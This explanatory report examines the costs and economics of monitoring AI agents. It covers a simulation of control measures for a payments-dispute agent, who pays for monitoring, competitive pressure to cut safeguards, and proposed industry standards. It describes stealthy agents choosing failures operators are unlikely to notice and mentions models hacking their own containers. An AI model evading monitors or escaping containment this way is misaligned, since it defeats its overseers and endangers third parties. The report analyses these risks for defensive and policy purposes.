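Lim, who has worked in financial services and payments, asks what happens without that access. The paper's example is a national payments operator that uses a foreign supplier's model to sort disputed transactions. The operator controls its own data and, if the contract allows, can record the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. It cannot see inside the model or control when the model changes.

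The operator can still use its own smaller model to score the agent's outputs and have people audit the most suspicious ones. It cannot use activation probes without the supplier's help. To keep its red-team results valid, the operator also needs a contract that fixes the model's version or at least requires notice of changes.

An alert is also harder for an operator to investigate without full access to the model. Suppose the monitor flags that the agent is gradually recommending more holds on payments to one type of merchant. Investigators with full access could read the model's internal records and rerun the same version on old cases. The operator has only its own logs, a model that may have changed since, and whatever support the supplier has agreed to provide.

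Lim measures the cost of missing access as the minimum cost of keeping failures below a target with limited access, minus the minimum cost of doing so with full access. This difference can include the cost of contracts for logs and audit rights, a gateway that holds the agent's actions until they pass a check, staff who can challenge the supplier's assurances, and work the agent can no longer do.

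Lim simulated 1.35 million dispute cases to estimate these effects, using 20 combinations of access, ten control methods and three types of agent. The simulation's "catastrophic" failures range from one wrongly held payment to a recommendation that could disrupt the settlement of payments between banks.

| Change | Catastrophic failures | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a gateway | Fall from 5.53% to 3.13% | Successful interventions rise from 0.47% to 39.52% |
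| Going from no input and output logs to complete logs | Fall from 6.17% to 3.41% | Failures that investigators could explain rise from 0% to 78.57% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | Fall from 4.48% to 0.60% | Task success falls from 84.51% to 60.06% |

These averages are precise because they cover many cases, but the cases are artificial. The agents follow scripts instead of using language models, the disputes are invented, and the costs are not measured in any currency. Some results follow directly from the design, such as the 100% diagnosis rate with full access to the model's internal records. Lim chose the 20 access combinations by hand, so those with a gateway may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the failure rate. Lim presents the study as a test of whether the concept can be measured, and warns against treating the figures as estimates for any real payment system.

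The simulation also varied the share of cases that reviewers could audit, from 2% to 20%. The published averages combine results from all these shares, so they do not show how much protection each one provided.

A stricter comparison required a catastrophic failure rate of at most 1% and a task success rate of at least 75%. With an honest agent, 90% of the access combinations could meet both targets, but only 35% could when the agent chose failures the operator was unlikely to see. The second case is the closest to what a control argument assumes. With a looser target that ignored usefulness, limited access sometimes looked cheaper than full access. Lim attributes this to costs moving elsewhere, for example when an operator saves on monitoring by giving the agent less to do.

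### Alternatives to monitoring

Restricting tools in Lim's simulation avoided about four failures per 100 cases but lost about 24 successes, or six for each failure avoided. That is worthwhile if a failure costs much more than the work of resolving six disputes. A company can often lose fewer successes per failure avoided by removing only the most dangerous permissions. For example, an agent that fixes software may never need to delete a live database, so banning deletion would barely limit its work.

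A company that uses a weaker model relies on an inability argument instead of a control argument. It gives up the tasks that only the stronger model can do, and may get slower or poorer work on the rest. A weaker model may also make more unintentional mistakes. Lim's careless agent caused catastrophic failures in 6.82% of cases, compared with 4.47% for the stealthy one, so a model too weak to plan an attack could still do more damage than one that can.

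Declining the task removes the risk from the agent, but it also removes the benefit of the work unless a person does it instead. A company can also withhold an entire product, at least for a time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

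The next table compares the options for 1,000 tasks, each worth $50 if completed. The completion rates with full and narrow permissions roughly follow Lim's simulation, and the other numbers are invented. Computing for the stronger model costs $5 per task, monitoring adds 20% to that, and computing for the weaker model costs $1 per task.

| Option | Tasks completed | Computing cost | Value after computing |
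|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model with monitoring | 850 | $6,000 | $36,500 |
| Weaker model without monitoring | 650 | $1,000 | $31,500 |
| Stronger model with narrow permissions, without monitoring | 600 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Declining the tasks | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Monitoring costs $1,000 here, far less than the value lost by restricting the agent. But if a completed task were worth less than $25, the weaker model would be the better choice.

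The table also omits staff and engineering costs. If these came to $5,000 for the monitored agent, its advantage over the weaker model would disappear. A company with ten times as many tasks could spread the same engineering cost over all of them, so monitoring favours large users. A small company may do better with a weaker model or narrower permissions, even if monitoring needs little computing.

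### Who bears the cost?

According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said in August that the monitoring overhead reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. On 3 September OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". In that announcement, OpenAI did not repeat the August assurance or say who would pay. The assurance was about research, so it does not settle whether Astra's prices cover the monitoring of customers' agents.

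Fortune (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, reached 70% in October 2025. At that margin, $100 of revenue required about $30 of computing. If monitoring added 20% to all of it, the computing would cost $36. OpenAI could absorb the extra $6, which would lower its margin to 64%, or recover it by raising prices 6%. If only half the computing involved tools and needed monitoring, a 3% price rise would be enough.

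OpenAI's 2025 accounts suggest a similar scale. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Even if the entire cost of revenue had been monitored inference, a 20% overhead would have added $1.5 billion, or about 7% of that loss. While a company is losing money, its investors pay any monitoring costs it does not pass on to customers.

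These calculations assume OpenAI can obtain more chips. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) notes that limited computing can prevent AI companies from meeting all the demand for their services. If OpenAI had to run its monitors on chips that would otherwise serve customers, a 20% overhead would reduce the work it could sell by a sixth. In the same example, it would lose almost $17 of every $100 in revenue, nearly three times the $6 cost of buying extra computing. Customers would face tighter usage limits or longer waits, even if prices stayed the same.

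Raising prices could also be difficult. Altman said in June that customers had never mentioned cost before but that it was now "all of a sudden a huge issue". A separate charge for monitoring would give customers a reason to ask to have it switched off, as many already do with slow approval requests.

Beyond what they are billed, customers lose work to false alarms, and some must supply their own reviewers. They may also lose service when a monitor fails. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, asked whether people would accept systems that stop whenever monitoring does. A monitor that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for almost nine hours a year, during which customers' agents would have to stop or run unmonitored.

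If a developer saves money by monitoring less, some of the added risk falls on people who never agreed to it. In the July test, Hugging Face had to deal with the attack even though it was not OpenAI's customer.

### Will competition lead companies to cut safeguards?

If a developer monitors all its agents at a 20% overhead, a rival with the same chips and no monitoring can run 20% more agent work, which it can use to train models or serve customers. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

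OpenAI and Anthropic have responded differently to the same pressures. OpenAI announced its training pause in August, just after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made pausing its most capable models unnecessary. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but told Axios that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

A company under pressure could weaken its monitoring without switching it off. It could raise the alarm threshold, review a smaller sample or leave vacancies unfilled, and outsiders might never know. In the earlier table, cutting reviewers from 20 to five saves $2.25 million a year and raises the risk only from 0.12% to 0.14%. Because the first cuts add little risk, managers may feel safe making more, but going from half of one reviewer's time to a tenth doubles the risk.

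Internal rules offer some protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with high-risk capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But the company's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and they also face competitive pressure.

Monitoring may become cheaper. According to The Decoder, OpenAI engineers cut the cost of inference for ChatGPT users without an account by more than half, though it is unclear whether the savings extend to the full product. But cheaper inference reduces the cost of the agent's work as well as the monitor's. If $100 of work and $20 of monitoring both became half as expensive, a developer that monitors would still pay 20% more than a rival that doesn't. To narrow that gap, monitoring costs must fall faster than agent costs, for example through better probes. Total spending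 could still rise if, as Altman expects, AI runs constantly and acts without waiting for a request.

Incidents give companies a selfish reason to keep monitoring. The security researcher Joshua Saxe said OpenAI behaved as a "rational microeconomic actor" in its August pause, and that nobody wants to train models that hack their own containers and create legal liability. Mowshowitz agrees that self-interest played a part, but says OpenAI had long been less cautious than even its own interests required. He thinks underinvestment in alignment, oversight and infrastructure is hurting profits across the industry.

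A developer's self-interest gives less protection when most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose an incident would do $10 billion of damage, and the developer would pay $1 billion of that. A monitor that lowers the yearly chance of the incident by two percentage points prevents $200 million of expected damage a year but saves the developer only $20 million. If the monitor costs $50 million a year, the company loses money by running it, even though society as a whole benefits.

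Liability law can close part of this gap by making the developer pay for more of the damage. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability but says regulation is also needed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone would leave the incentives wrong. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds that amount, further damage does not increase what it could lose in a lawsuit.

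### Shared standards

If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful developer would lose less by monitoring. All of them could also raise prices to cover the cost without losing customers to a cheaper, unmonitored competitor. After the August announcement, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School called for universal policies and standards across AI companies.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass successive capability thresholds. One stated aim is to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on how well a model can be monitored, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Such a rule could reduce the advantage of unreadable reasoning, since a developer that used a looped design to save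 computing might fail the test.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Infocom reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

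Anthropic's proposal, published hours earlier, relies more on law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by the company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists five main elements:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
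- outside evaluators with employee-like access
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

Amodei argues that only law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Nobody outside the company can check the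 original date of its postponed training run.

Mandatory audits could fix that, but only if the auditors can see what matters. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. A monitoring standard would face the same difficulty. If it required companies to devote a minimum share of computing to monitoring, a company could comply by running a large, ineffective monitor. A standard would be harder to satisfy cheaply if it required the monitor to catch a minimum share of attacks in independent tests and included checks that the monitor covers every relevant workload. It would also reward companies that found more efficient methods.

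Rival companies might do some of the checking. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Each would use the other's models through the ordinary programming interface. This might expose dangerous behaviour, but it would reveal little about a rival's internal agents or the staff who answer its alerts.

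A national standard would still leave foreign competitors free to spend less on monitoring. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks the US lead over China is far too short for that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. His argument concerns the pace of AI development as a whole, and a monitoring requirement that used a few per cent of total computing would use up much less of the lead.

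American legislation also faces a likely presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers hard to reach without weakening the rules. He thinks narrower measures have a better chance, possibly including mandatory incident reports to Congress. Such reports would give companies more to lose when their safeguards fail, but they would cover only failures that someone noticed.
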